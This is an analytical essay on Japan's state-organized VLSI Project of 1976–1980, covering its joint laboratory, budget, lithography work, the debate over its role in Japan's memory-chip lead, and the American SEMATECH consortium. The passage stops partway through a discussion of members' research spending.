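# Japan's VLSI Project (1976–1980) as a model of state-organized chip catch-up

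## How the VLSI Project was set up and run

The VLSI Project was a Japanese research program that ran from 1976 to 1980. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and five competing electronics firms (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) used it to develop the manufacturing technology for very large scale integration (VLSI), putting tens of thousands of transistors or more on one chip. The firms formed a consortium, the VLSI Technology Research Association, to do joint research for a fixed term, partly with public money. Within a few years Japanese firms led the world in memory chips, and the project became the standard example of a state organizing rivals to catch up with a technological leader. Economists and historians still disagree about how much the project contributed to that lead. An unrelated American defense program that began in 1978 has the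 same name.

### Memory chips, lithography and the learning curve

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the standard working memory of computers. It stores each bit in a cell with a capacitor and a transistor. The capacitor is charged for a one and empty for a zero, and the transistor is the switch through which the computer reads or changes the charge. The memory is called "dynamic" because the charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it. Manufacturers sell DRAM in generations, each with four times the capacity of the last, such as 16K (about 16,000 bits), 64K, 256K and 1M (about a million bits).

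Fitting four times as many cells on a chip of the same size requires shrinking each cell to a quarter of its area, which means making the lines in the circuit pattern half as wide. In the mid-1970s Japanese firms were developing 16K chips with lines 3 to 5 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) wide. A 1M chip was three generations away, and halving the line width with each generation would reduce a 4-micron line to half a micron. Larger chips and more compact cells reduced the need for narrower lines somewhat, but engineers still expected a 1M chip to need lines of about a micron or less.

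Lithography, the drawing of the pattern on the silicon wafer, sets that width. Langlois and Steinmueller, in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, compare it to a photographic enlarger. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern and exposes a sensitive film on the wafer. As the lines approach the wavelength of the light, the image blurs. One remedy is the stepper, which uses a lens to shrink the image of an oversized mask about tenfold and prints it on the wafer one chip at a time. X-rays, which have a much shorter wavelength, could replace the light. An electron beam can draw still finer lines without a mask, but it is slow because it traces each shape in turn. Chipmakers needed electron-beam machines anyway to make the masks, which is why Tanimitsu (谷光), in *超LSI国家プロジェクト* ("The VLSI National Project"), ranks the electron-beam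 machine first among fine-patterning tools and the stepper second.

A firm that can make a chip still needs experience to make it cheaply. Early in the life of a new chip, as much as 90 percent of output can be defective, but with experience the share can fall below 10 percent. This improvement is the main source of the learning curve, the fall in unit cost as a producer's cumulative output grows. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments by individual firms over seven DRAM generations between 1974 and 1992 to estimate the curve's slope. They found that unit cost fell by 20 percent on average with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, going from one million chips to eight million cuts unit cost roughly in half. The firm that reaches eight million first can charge a price at which a rival still on its first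 million loses money.

Much of the older literature uses a higher rate of 28 percent, which would cut the cost to 37 percent of its starting level after three doublings. Irwin and Klenow traced that number to a correlation between average chip prices and total output from 1964 to 1975, with nothing else held constant, so the lower rate is more credible.

They also found that a firm learns three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another firm, so the leader keeps most of its advantage. But little learning carries over from one generation of chips to the next, with only a marginal effect in two generations and none in the other five. A latecomer that is ready to make a new generation at the same time as the leaders can therefore start on the learning curve with them. More recent estimates by Goldberg and Juhász also show learning within firms, along with substantial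 spillovers across borders, in which knowledge gained by one firm benefits firms in other countries.

### IBM's "Future System"

In the spring of 1974, officials at MITI, managers at the state telephone company NTT and executives of the computer makers received an unsigned document of 40 to 50 pages by mail. It described a plan at IBM, the American company that dominated computing, for a new line of machines called "Future System". According to the document, IBM would be using one-million-bit memory chips by 1980.

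In Tanimitsu's account, the document originated in an antitrust case that Telex, an American maker of computer peripherals, brought against IBM in 1972. IBM had to disclose some of its plans in court, and Toshio Ikeda, who had built up Fujitsu's computer business, obtained the details through contacts in the United States. He and researchers at NTT wrote them up and posted them anonymously to alert the rest of the industry. Japanese firms had just finished developing 4K chips and were starting on 16K. Okuyama (奥山, 2011), in *半導体の歴史* ("The History of Semiconductors"), calculates that at three years per generation a 1M chip was twelve years away, while IBM seemed to be promising one in six years.

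The firms could not ignore this. IBM had sales of about ¥4 trillion in 1974 and spent ¥300 billion on research and development. Fujitsu, the largest Japanese computer maker, had sales of ¥240 billion, less than IBM's research budget. IBM held 62 percent of the world computer market, while the six Japanese makers together held a little over 3 percent.

Protection at home was also ending. Japan liberalized chip imports in 1974 under American pressure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. The government had promised to open the computer industry to foreign capital and imports in December 1975, and to foreign software the following April. To prepare, MITI had pushed the six computer makers into three pairs in 1971. By 1975 it had paid them ¥57 billion to develop machines that could compete with IBM's System/370, but the partners in each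 pair kept competing with each other.

IBM gave up the Future System in February 1975 because it judged the project too ambitious. MITI began drafting its response in March, and Japanese planners learned of the cancellation only afterwards. The rumor gave the idea of a large chip program urgency, a technical target and a date, but the idea did not depend wholly on it. Shoji Tanaka, a physicist at the University of Tokyo, had put a national project on the "ultimate LSI" at the top of a list of proposals that went to MITI in June 1974, months before he heard of IBM's plan.

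### Who wanted a joint laboratory

MITI had supported about forty research associations by then, and none had a laboratory where researchers from competing firms worked together. Accounts differ on where the idea came from. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, the earliest detailed study in English, credits the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. One of its leaders, Tomisaburo Hashimoto, complained in 1975 that Japan had too many computer makers to cope with IBM and called for a single development organization. In Sakakibara's account, MITI was skeptical and expected the firms to resist. Langlois and Steinmueller, who draw on later research, write that MITI pressed for the single laboratory because the ministry saw political value in it.

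Tanimitsu's version makes the two easier to reconcile. The party and the finance ministry wanted fewer firms and less duplicated spending, and Takeyasu Okabe, the MITI official in charge of the plan, designed the project in response. He reasoned that the jump from 16K to 1M was too hard and too expensive for separate groups, and that there was no time, because a rival machine by 1982 would need chips by 1979. Okuyama adds that Okabe took the basic arrangement from a project NTT was setting up, in which firms would do research together and then compete freely with the results. Sakakibara himself reports that the firms felt they had to accept "a bureaucrat's blueprint", which also suggests that the ministry drafted the plan, whoever first had the idea.

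No one disputes that the firms feared for their independence and trade secrets and wanted money without conditions. They first asked the state for half of the roughly ¥300 billion that they thought a competing computer would cost. Okabe narrowed the program to chips. The firms then argued for a small joint laboratory confined to basic research, and for near-term targets of 64K to 128K. MITI wanted a large laboratory and a target of 1M to 2M, because it thought public money should go to riskier work. Tanimitsu and Okuyama both judge that MITI largely got its way, though the budget suggests that it did not on the laboratory's size.

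Accounts of the project's target differ. Langlois and Steinmueller say it was 256K at first, and that the planners hastily raised it to 1M when Matsushita, a firm outside the project, announced a chip that already met the goal. Tanimitsu says the planners of the joint laboratory aimed at the 1M class from the beginning, because IBM was believed to be building chips of that class.

### The association and its laboratories

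The five firms founded the association in March 1976 in two groups, with Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi in one and NEC and Toshiba in the other. Oki Electric, the sixth computer maker, did not join. Sakakibara writes that Oki was in serious financial difficulty and that the reorganization squeezed it out. Tanimitsu gives another reason, that Oki had stopped designing its own large computers and relied on an American partner for them. MITI's first plan left out Mitsubishi, whose president went to the ministry day after day to ask for admission. The five firms disliked the joint laboratory, but none wanted to be the only one without the subsidy.

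Sony, Sharp and Matsushita, which made large numbers of chips for consumer goods, were not in the association. Sigurdson (2004) explains in *VLSI Revisited* that it admitted only computer makers because its purpose was to support mainframe computers, which the government regarded as a matter of national security. NTT ran its own project with Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC from 1975 to 1981, worth about ¥40 billion. The two sides agreed in July 1975 to avoid duplicating each other's work, but the projects remained separate organizations.

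The association divided the research among a joint laboratory and two group laboratories on the company side.

| Laboratory | Task | Staff in first year | Staff at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory, Kawasaki | "Common and basic" technology | 54 | 100 |
| Fujitsu-Hitachi-Mitsubishi group laboratory | Applied technology, high-density devices | 65 | 400 |
| NEC-Toshiba group laboratory | Applied technology, high-precision devices | 186 | 370 |

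At full strength, the joint laboratory had about one in nine of the project's staff. The group laboratories were separate sites largely in name, since their staff worked in the member firms' buildings. Sakakibara found that little information passed between these laboratories.

The presidents of the five firms formed the board, which met two or three times a year and decided little. Its chair was to alternate between the two groups of firms. A general committee of vice presidents and managing directors met monthly and made the final decisions. Below it, department managers sat on an administrative committee and a technical committee. The technical committee chose research topics and allocated people and money.

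Choosing a site took half a year because several firms proposed their own premises. The association settled on a floor of NEC's new central research laboratories in Kawasaki, close to most of the other firms' laboratories. To keep NEC from gaining an advantage as host, the association gave the joint laboratory a separate entrance and dining room.

### Inside the joint laboratory

Yasuo Tarui, a pioneer of Japanese semiconductor research, came on loan from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory to head the joint laboratory. He first had to find topics that competitors would talk to each other about, and discussion of this took about a year. He chose work that every firm needed but none relied on for its competitive advantage. Silicon crystals qualified easily, since all five firms bought their wafers from outside suppliers, and so did the machines for fine patterning. Tarui left out circuit design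 because it was too close to the products, as he recalls in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

Six teams did the work. Three worked on lithography, under leaders from Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba. The other three worked on crystals, led by a researcher from the Electrotechnical Laboratory; processing, led by one from Mitsubishi; and testing and devices, led by one from NEC. Each team drew most of its members from its leader's firm but had to include people from other firms.

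The lithography teams worked in parallel, each designing its own electron-beam machine. They had two years to build a first prototype, in which they could try bold ideas. They then compared results and built a second machine that had to meet the final specification. About fifty outside companies, including Canon and Nikon, helped build experimental equipment. Sigurdson stresses that they were paid suppliers without a seat in the project's discussions. Tanimitsu puts more emphasis on how they benefited. In his account, the project covered the cost of prototypes that they could hardly have risked on their own, and five customers who were usually vague with them now told them jointly what they needed.

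Tarui picked his own staff. He started with about twenty engineers he knew personally, listed others based on their records, and asked the firms to lend them. Most of the staff were under 40. Choosing them himself mattered because firms commonly sent their weaker people to joint projects. The four-year limit made it easier for firms to lend good ones.

The firms kept evaluating the researchers they had lent. The association told them the researchers' working hours and team leaders' opinions, but it set no grades and paid no bonuses. Masato Nebashi, its managing director, feared that researchers who felt cut off from their employers would not cooperate. Sakakibara believes the arrangement let researchers deal frankly with one another. But it could also have made them guarded, because their promotions depended on firms that competed with their colleagues' employers. Sakakibara had no laboratory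 with different rules to compare, so his explanation is a plausible guess.

Nebashi, a retired MITI official with long experience of national projects, handled the outside negotiations and the disputes among the firms and left the research entirely to Tarui. By his own account, he spent four years drinking with the staff to find out what was bothering them. NEC did not allow alcohol in its laboratories, so he turned his office into a bar. A participant called it "management by whisky". More formally, some forty researchers met once or twice a month to hear recent results, and every Saturday the teams opened their rooms to each other. The planners also chose some problems because they concerned everyone, such as wafer warping, which mattered as much to the design of the lithography machines as to heat treatment.

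Participants told an interviewer for the broadcaster NHK that one firm had often already solved a problem that was troubling another, and that the answer slipped out in ordinary conversation. Tanimitsu quotes them and heard much the same from colleagues who had taken part. He had worked at Mitsubishi, which the industry ranked among the weaker of the five firms in chips, and he acknowledges that it had more to learn than the others. Sakakibara also relied on interviews with leading participants and on the association's own records, neither of which is likely to include much about what the firms held back.

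### The budget

Langlois and Steinmueller give the official total as ¥73.7 billion over four years, about $330 million at the time. Public funds covered ¥29.1 billion, or 39 percent. Only 15 to 20 percent of the total (¥11 billion to ¥15 billion, or roughly ¥3 billion to ¥4 billion a year) went to the joint laboratory. The firms spent the rest in their own laboratories.

So even if the state had paid for the whole joint laboratory, at least ¥14 billion, about half of the public money, would still have supported research inside the companies. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute this to resistance from the firms, which they say accepted the joint laboratory in order to get the private research subsidies they really wanted. Tarui's recollections, published by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, are consistent with these figures. He regrets that nobody walked American reporters down the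 laboratory's corridor, because they would have seen how small it was and worried less.

Sakakibara estimates that the whole program's annual budget was two to three times what the five firms might otherwise have spent on semiconductor research, though part of it went on American equipment. The budget was modest by American standards, and the chairman of Texas Instruments said his company could and did bear such an expense alone.

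Sources describe the public money in two ways. Langlois and Steinmueller call it a subsidy, and Sakakibara speaks of "repayable interest-free loans". The Japanese term, *hojokin*, normally translates as "subsidy", but MITI's research subsidies of this type came with a condition: if the research led to profits, the firms had to pay the money back out of them, without interest. Both descriptions are therefore right, and the value of the gift depends on what happened later. If the firms never had to repay, they received the full ¥29.1 billion. If they repaid all of it after eight years, at a time when borrowing would have cost them 7 percent, the gift was the interest they saved, worth about ¥12 billion at the outset. (The eight years and the 7 percent are only an illustration.)

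The totals also vary. Most Japanese accounts round to ¥70 billion, with ¥30 billion from the state and about ¥8 billion from each firm, and these figures are consistent. Sigurdson gives a total of ¥60 billion, split equally between the state and the firms. The equal split may come from MITI's original plan, under which the state was to pay half of ¥70 billion, before budget negotiations reduced that amount. The history museum's figure of ¥110 billion probably covers both projects, since it equals the ¥70 billion plus NTT's ¥40 billion.

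### What came out of it

By March 1980 the project had built three types of electron-beam lithography machine that could draw lines of one micron or less at high speed. Tarui, judging his own work, claimed that Japan had caught up with IBM in semiconductor technology and seemed to have passed it in electron-beam lithography. But chipmakers kept printing circuits with light for far longer than he or almost anyone else expected. The laboratory also worked with Nikon and other equipment makers on steppers, which print circuits with light.

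The crystal team studied defects that appeared in silicon during the repeated heating involved in chipmaking. It traced them to carbon and oxygen in the crystal, and attributed warping to uneven oxygen content and uneven temperature. This gave wafer makers specific causes to correct. Other teams built equipment that etched with ionized gas instead of liquid chemicals, and a laser scanner that located faults on finished chips.

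The association filed more than 1,000 patent applications. About half came from the joint laboratory, which had a ninth of the staff and at most a fifth of the money. Patents are a poor measure of the joint laboratory's relative productivity, however, because the group laboratories did applied work close to future products, which firms often prefer to keep secret. Of the applications in Sakakibara's breakdown, 58 percent had a single applicant and 16 percent were joint inventions by researchers from different firms. Tarui conceded that 16 percent might look low but took it as a sign of real interaction. It probably was, for competitors who had fought for months over the laboratory's location, although about five in six inventions still involved no collaboration between firms.

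Critics in Japan complained that the joint laboratory had produced little that was original. Tarui replied that it had never tried to. He said a basic idea takes five to ten years to prove, and he had four years, with a full staff for only the last two. The laboratory systematically tested ideas that already existed in the firms.

The project ended on schedule in March 1980. The firms divided the equipment among themselves without dispute, and all the researchers returned to their employers. Nebashi became an executive at IBM Japan. The two group laboratories continued joint development until 1986.

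## Did the project cause Japan's lead in memory chips?

In a 2018 white paper, METI, MITI's successor ministry, credited the VLSI Project with raising Japan's share of the world chip market from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. It also said that products using the project's results brought in more than ¥2.2 trillion over the five years from 1983, about thirty times the cost of the research.

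Others who credit the project point to the technology. As evidence of success, Sakakibara quotes Tarui, who thought Japan had caught up with IBM by 1980. Sakakibara also cites a study for the US Congress, which found that imports' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80 percent in the project's first years to about 50 percent in 1980. Sigurdson writes that the project firmly raised the manufacturing technology of all five firms, and that Japan's chip industry was the most advanced in the world from about 1984 to 1990. He is more cautious about market share, calling the project "a contributing factor".

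METI's figures cannot show whether the project caused Japan's lead. The ¥2.2 trillion is revenue, and the firms would have sold many of those chips, or similar ones, without the project. The rise in market share took place over thirteen years, and the project ran for only four of them. The yen also nearly doubled in value against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which would raise Japan's share of a market measured in dollars.

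### The timing

Japanese firms were gaining ground before the project could have had much effect, which is one reason to doubt its importance. Langlois and Steinmueller describe the project but attribute Japan's rise mainly to domestic demand, investment patterns and the timing of market developments. The table combines their figures for Japan's peak share of each DRAM generation with production dates from *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008).

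| Generation | First commercial production | First producer | Japan's peak share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 1975 | Texas Instruments | 17 |
| 16K | 1977 | Mostek (US) | 41 |
| 64K | 1980 | Hitachi | 71 |
| 256K | 1983 | Fujitsu | 92 |
| 1M | 1986 | Toshiba | 96 |

The later shares are probably somewhat too high. The American and Japanese figures add up to 100 percent in every generation, which suggests that they omit producers in other countries. They also exclude the chips that IBM and AT&T made for their own use. Chuma and Hashimoto put Japan's share of the whole DRAM market at more than 70 percent until around 1990.

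Japanese firms made their breakthrough with the 16K chip. By mid-1979 they had 42 percent of the market (slightly above the peak in the table because this figure comes from a different source). The project still had nine months to run, and its joint laboratory had been fully staffed for little more than a year. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute the gain to events in the United States, where a recession had delayed American investment in 16K production and the three leading producers then had unexpected trouble making the chip.

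The largest jump came with the 64K chip, which Hitachi began selling in the year the project ended. According to Langlois and Steinmueller, Japanese firms settled early on a conservative design that let them scale up their existing processes, while American firms insisted on radical new designs and new processes. Intel, Mostek and National had production problems, which gave the Japanese firms a head start down the learning curve.

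Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, gives the project more credit for this generation. He writes that 64K production brought in new techniques, such as etching with ionized gas, and that the project helped Japanese chipmakers advance quickly by supplying these techniques. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a firm can use new equipment to make a conservative design. But a chip that went on sale in 1980 could have drawn only on the project's earlier results, and would probably have drawn more on the applied work done in the firms' own buildings than on the work of the joint laboratory.

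The project's timing fits better with Japan's lead in 256K and 1M chips. Japan already led by then, but Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carries over from one generation to the next, so leading in 64K chips did not guarantee leading in 256K chips. The project's work on silicon defects, etching and lithography may have helped Japanese firms stay ahead. The withdrawal of their rivals also helped. The rapid expansion of 64K production drove prices down, and a recession hit the American industry in 1985. All the American firms that sold DRAM on the open market then stopped making it, except Texas Instruments, which made its DRAM in Japan, and Micron, which made it in Idaho.

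### Other reasons for Japan's rise

Japanese chipmakers had a large home market for consumer electronics chips, which American firms took less seriously. In the early 1970s nearly half of the integrated circuits sold in Japan went into desktop calculators. Japan's consumer electronics industry was worth ¥1.7 trillion in 1973, compared with less than ¥0.5 trillion for its computer production. Calculator orders paid for large-scale production and led the firms to CMOS, a low-power type of circuit. American firms preferred another type, NMOS, for their early memory chips because it was cheaper at the time. By 1983 or 1984 CMOS had become cheaper, and much of the Americans' experience was obsolete.

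Lower costs help to explain why Japanese firms stayed ahead in memory chips, but not how they got ahead, because their costs fell below their rivals' only after they had taken the lead in 64K chips.

Kim (2013), in *Interfirm Cooperation in Japan's Integrated Circuit Industry, 1960s–1970s*, adds that chipmakers learned a great deal by designing chips jointly with their customers. Former engineers and managers from NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu told Kim about long collaborations with makers of calculators and telephone equipment. But many of the calculator chips were custom designs, while DRAM is a standard product, so this experience probably improved the firms' general chipmaking skill more than their memory designs.

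Japanese chipmakers also had the advantage of being divisions of large electrical companies, so they could draw on the parent's earnings in a bad year. Most American chipmakers were independent and earned less than the average American manufacturer. In a downturn they cut investment and laid off workers, so they were short of capacity when demand recovered. The delayed American expansion in 16K chips fits this pattern. Sigurdson says Japanese companies kept investing income from other sectors in chips until the early 1990s.

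Japanese firms also made better chips. Their defect rate in the early 1980s was probably between a tenth and a half of the American rate, according to Langlois and Steinmueller. The project's research on silicon may have contributed, but American firms later closed much of the gap by copying Japanese quality control and preventive maintenance, which suggests that factory management explained much of the difference.

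The state telephone company NTT pushed in the same direction. It needed reliable memory for its switching systems and inspected equipment and parts against its own technical standards before approving them. It also had a separate VLSI program with Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. Chuma and Hashimoto list the organizations that first presented each generation of DRAM at the main chip-design conferences and in the field's main journal. NTT and NEC are both listed for the 64K chip in 1978, the 256K chip in 1980 and the 1M chip in 1984. The joint laboratory deliberately avoided circuit design, so NTT's program may well have done more than the laboratory for the memory chips themselves. But NTT's program was not indispensable, since Toshiba had no part in it and was the first to sell a 1M chip.

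If NTT deserves much of the credit, the VLSI Project's share shrinks but the state's does not. The government owned NTT, which, like the VLSI Project, organized research with competing firms.

Matsushita is a better test of what a firm could do without such help, since it belonged to neither program. As the previous section mentioned, it announced a chip that already met the project's original target, which Langlois and Steinmueller give as 256K. The first 256K memories on Chuma and Hashimoto's list date from 1980, so Matsushita's chip may have matched the target in density without being a complete memory. Matsushita was also among the first to present a 16M chip, in 1988, so a Japanese firm could evidently reach the technical frontier by itself. Making chips cheaply in large numbers is harder, and project members did better at it. In each generation from 64K to 16M, a member was the first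 to sell chips. But the members were already among Japan's strongest electronics firms when MITI chose them, so this is weak evidence that membership was the reason.

### What became of the lithography research

Half of the joint laboratory's teams worked on lithography, and much of their effort went into electron beams and X-rays because the planners expected light to become too coarse in the 1980s. But engineers kept improving the optical machines, and chipmakers still printed circuits with light when Langlois and Steinmueller wrote in the late 1990s. Sigurdson reports that this progress removed much of the reason for a second stage of the project, which many researchers had wanted. American complaints about unfair subsidies were the other obstacle.

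Sigurdson also attributes the project's success to MITI officials who could forecast the next ten years. But those officials forecast lithography incorrectly, as did nearly everyone else in the industry.

The research failed to replace light for printing chips. But chipmakers needed electron-beam machines to make masks whichever method won, so a faster and more accurate machine was still useful. This benefit was smaller than the planners intended, because a mask maker draws a pattern once and a chip factory prints it many thousands of times.

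The stepper, which prints circuit patterns with light, mattered more. The American company GCA had about 90 percent of the world market until the early 1980s. Nikon brought out a successful stepper in 1980, and Canon followed in 1983. Japanese makers then dominated the business until the early 1990s, when the Dutch company ASML began to catch up.

Fujimura regards the project's work on lithography equipment as the key to the chipmakers' competitiveness. He argues that DRAM output depended heavily on lithography, and that at the 2 to 3 micron line widths then used in practice, the machine almost alone determined how fine a pattern a factory could print, so a better machine directly improved the chips. With later generations, better equipment was no longer enough, because engineers also had to adjust several process steps and materials to each other.

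Sigurdson reports that some company insiders go further and say only equipment makers benefited. Yet Nikon and Canon, as paid suppliers, had no right to the research results, only the experience of building the machines. The insiders complain that the researchers in Kawasaki had little support from their employers' business departments, and that the project neglected microprocessors, other logic chips and software.

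The fall in imported equipment is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. By one estimate that Sakakibara cites, the project spent a quarter to a third of its money on American equipment. That would be ¥18 billion to ¥25 billion, probably spent mostly in the early years, when the laboratories needed equipping. These purchases raised the import share at the start, and it would have fallen once they ended even if Japanese machines had not improved. The project's effect on steppers is easier to believe because Nikon and Canon went on to win customers abroad. But American chipmakers could buy those steppers too, which limits how much they can explain about Japan's lead in memory chips.

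### Would the firms have spent the money anyway?

The project could also have helped simply by paying for research. Scott Callon takes a view close to this in *Divided Sun*, his book on four MITI technology programs. According to MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), Callon concluded that a government cannot force competitors to cooperate. In MITI's supercomputer program, for example, Fujitsu barred visiting engineers from NEC and Hitachi from the bus to its research site in case they overheard trade secrets. Callon considers the VLSI Project the only one of the four that was even a partial success. He attributes this to subsidies that came when the firms were in financial crisis and to a fear of IBM strong enough to make them put aside their differences.

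Most of the budget went to the firms' own laboratories, and the firms were reluctant to accept the joint laboratory. Both facts support the emphasis on money. Langlois and Steinmueller take them largely from the work of the economist Martin Fransman. Subsidies of this kind merely increase firms' profits unless they lead the firms to do more research than they otherwise would.

Sakakibara estimated that the project's budget was two to three times what the firms might otherwise have spent, which implies that they would have spent ¥6 billion to ¥9 billion a year without the project. Their own contributions, excluding the public money, averaged about ¥11 billion a year. By this rough comparison, the subsidy led the firms to spend more of their own money as well.

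However, the estimate of ¥6 billion to ¥9 billion is probably too low. Sigurdson puts the addition to research funds in 1976 and 1977 at about ¥20 billion, or 3 to 4 percent of the industry's chip sales. By that measure, the five firms would have spent at most about 3.5 percent of sales on chip research without the project, which is little for companies trying to catch up in a fast-moving technology. They also had a reason to count research they had already planned as project work, because the state was paying 39 percent of the bill. Callon's explanation of how the money helped, that a subsidy keeps research going when a firm short of cash would otherwise cut it, still seems the most plausible. It is stronger for the lean early years than for 1979, when Japanese memory chips were selling well.

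### Evidence from later consortia

Studying a single project doesn't show what would have happened without it. Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara (not the Sakakibara who wrote the 1983 study) tried to address this by studying many Japanese research consortia.

Branstetter and Sakakibara's *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997) used data on individual firms' research spending and patents. It found that firms that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more patents out of what they spent. Part of the gain came from spillovers between members. The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. In their *Supplemental Materials* (1998), taking part in one more consortium in a year was associated with about 1 percent more patent applications in a simple model, and about 10 percent more in a model that compared each firm with itself over time.

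Their second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), covered consortia formed between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of them with usable data. For each one, they counted the members' patents in the technologies it targeted before, during and after the research, and compared them with the patents of similar firms that had not joined.

In one version of the analysis, members were already patenting about 60 percent more than the comparison firms in the year their consortium began, even after allowing for earlier patents and research budgets. Joint research could hardly have produced so much so soon, so the firms that joined were probably already stepping up their work in the field. When Branstetter and Sakakibara compared each firm with its own record in the same field, the advantage shrank to about 5 percent. The 5 percent figure is for American patents, which they treat as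 a measure of quality because Japanese firms filed in the United States only for their more promising inventions.

*The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity*, a later study of Japanese robot research by Lechevalier, also measured patent quality and found a positive effect. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) gives the effect as 13 percent.

Branstetter and Sakakibara also found that consortia did better when their members had expertise in similar technologies and when the research was basic. Consortia tended to do worse when their members sold competing products, though the evidence was less consistent. Larger budgets made little difference, which may mean that design matters more than money, or only that the spending data were poor. For 53 consortia, research managers had answered a survey about organization, including whether there was a central laboratory.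 The more centralized consortia did no better than the others.

The VLSI Project is not in the sample because it began in 1976. By these standards, it had both good and bad features. The five firms worked on similar technologies, and the joint laboratory kept to common and basic problems. But the firms were direct rivals, and most of the money went to applied research. The finding on centralization gives reason to doubt that the joint laboratory, the feature foreign governments most admired, was essential.

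An effect of 5 or even 13 percent on patents would be far too small to explain a rise from 17 to 92 percent of a market. The comparison is loose, though, because patents do not measure production costs or sales. In a business with a steep learning curve, a small technical lead can also grow into a large commercial one. The VLSI Project's effect could also have been larger than that of the 1980s consortia, because many of them targeted markets where Japanese firms were still minor players, and their members were richer than the project's five firms had been in 1976. If Callon is right that the subsidies worked because the firms were short of cash, an average over the later consortia understates what the same money did for the original five.

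## SEMATECH, the American response

American chipmakers began complaining about the VLSI Project before it ended. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, accused Japan of "targeting", which meant picking an industry, subsidizing its research and protecting its home market until its firms were ready to export. In 1980 MITI offered to license the project's patents to foreign companies, but this did not satisfy the Americans. The licenses did not provide the factory experience needed to make chips cheaply, and they did not open the Japanese market.

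Other Americans wanted to copy the project, but joint research by competitors was legally risky in the United States. A firm that lost an antitrust suit had to pay three times the damages. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this to actual damages for consortia that registered with the government.

After the slump of 1985, the US government also turned to trade policy. In the Semiconductor Trade Agreement of 1986, Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign firms sell more in Japan. A confidential side letter mentioned a foreign share of 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. The US government decided Japan was not keeping its promises and in April 1987 put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions.

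The same year, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of American chipmakers could threaten national security. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explains that the US military relied on having fewer but more advanced weapons than the Soviet Union. If American chipmakers declined, the military might come to depend on foreign suppliers for the chips in those weapons, or lose the skills needed to use new chips at all.

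SEMATECH was a research consortium for chip manufacturing. According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Japan's VLSI projects partly inspired its cooperative structure, because people in both countries believed the projects had greatly improved Japanese firms' technology. Martin Fransman's research, which gave reasons to doubt this belief, came out only after SEMATECH had opened.

### How SEMATECH worked

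Fourteen American companies, among them IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in August 1987. The Defense Department paid up to $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million. These limits favored large firms. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 percent of them, while one with $3 billion would have paid half a percent. Of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, about 220 were on loan from members for 6 to 30 months.

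The founders planned to develop better manufacturing methods, prove them on a pilot production line and then adapt them for members' products. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) gave the first target as high-yield production of two memory chips, one of them a 4M DRAM, with lines 0.8 microns wide. Lines of 0.5 microns were to follow from 1990.

Within a few years SEMATECH was mainly helping the companies that made chipmaking equipment. It spent less than $30 million on projects with them in 1989 and about $130 million, more than half its budget, in 1991. Its purchases of equipment for its own production lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. Webre had pointed out that many equipment makers were too small to afford much research. Competitors could also discuss equipment more easily than their own processes, as had been true at the joint laboratory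 in Kawasaki.

Some members disliked the change. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH was handing out grants to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

| | VLSI Project | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | About $130 million over four years, repayable out of profits | About $100 million a year until 1996 |
| Public share of the cost | 39 percent | About half |
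| Main use of the money | Research in members' own laboratories | Work in Austin, then projects with equipment makers |
| Role of equipment makers | Paid suppliers with no seat | Their own association, with a seat on the board |

SEMATECH copied the VLSI Project's shared site, researchers on loan, public money and focus on manufacturing technology that every member needed. It also excluded foreign firms. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese company with an American subsidiary, which Flamm and Wang identify as NEC and Irwin and Klenow as Hitachi. But SEMATECH put far more of its money into joint work than the VLSI Project had, and aimed for quicker results. About 80 percent of its research funds went to projects expected to produce something usable within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

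SEMATECH at first gave its members temporary exclusive use of its results. Equipment makers had to wait a year before selling machines developed with SEMATECH's help to non-members. Both non-members and equipment makers objected, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

### What happened to members' research spending

Webre estimated that American chipmakers and equipment makers spent $700 million to $800 million a year on research into commercial chip manufacturing. SEMATECH's planned budget of $250 million would have raised this by about a third, but only if the firms kept spending as much of their own money as before. Irwin and Klenow, who had earlier estimated the slope of the learning curve, tested whether the firms did.

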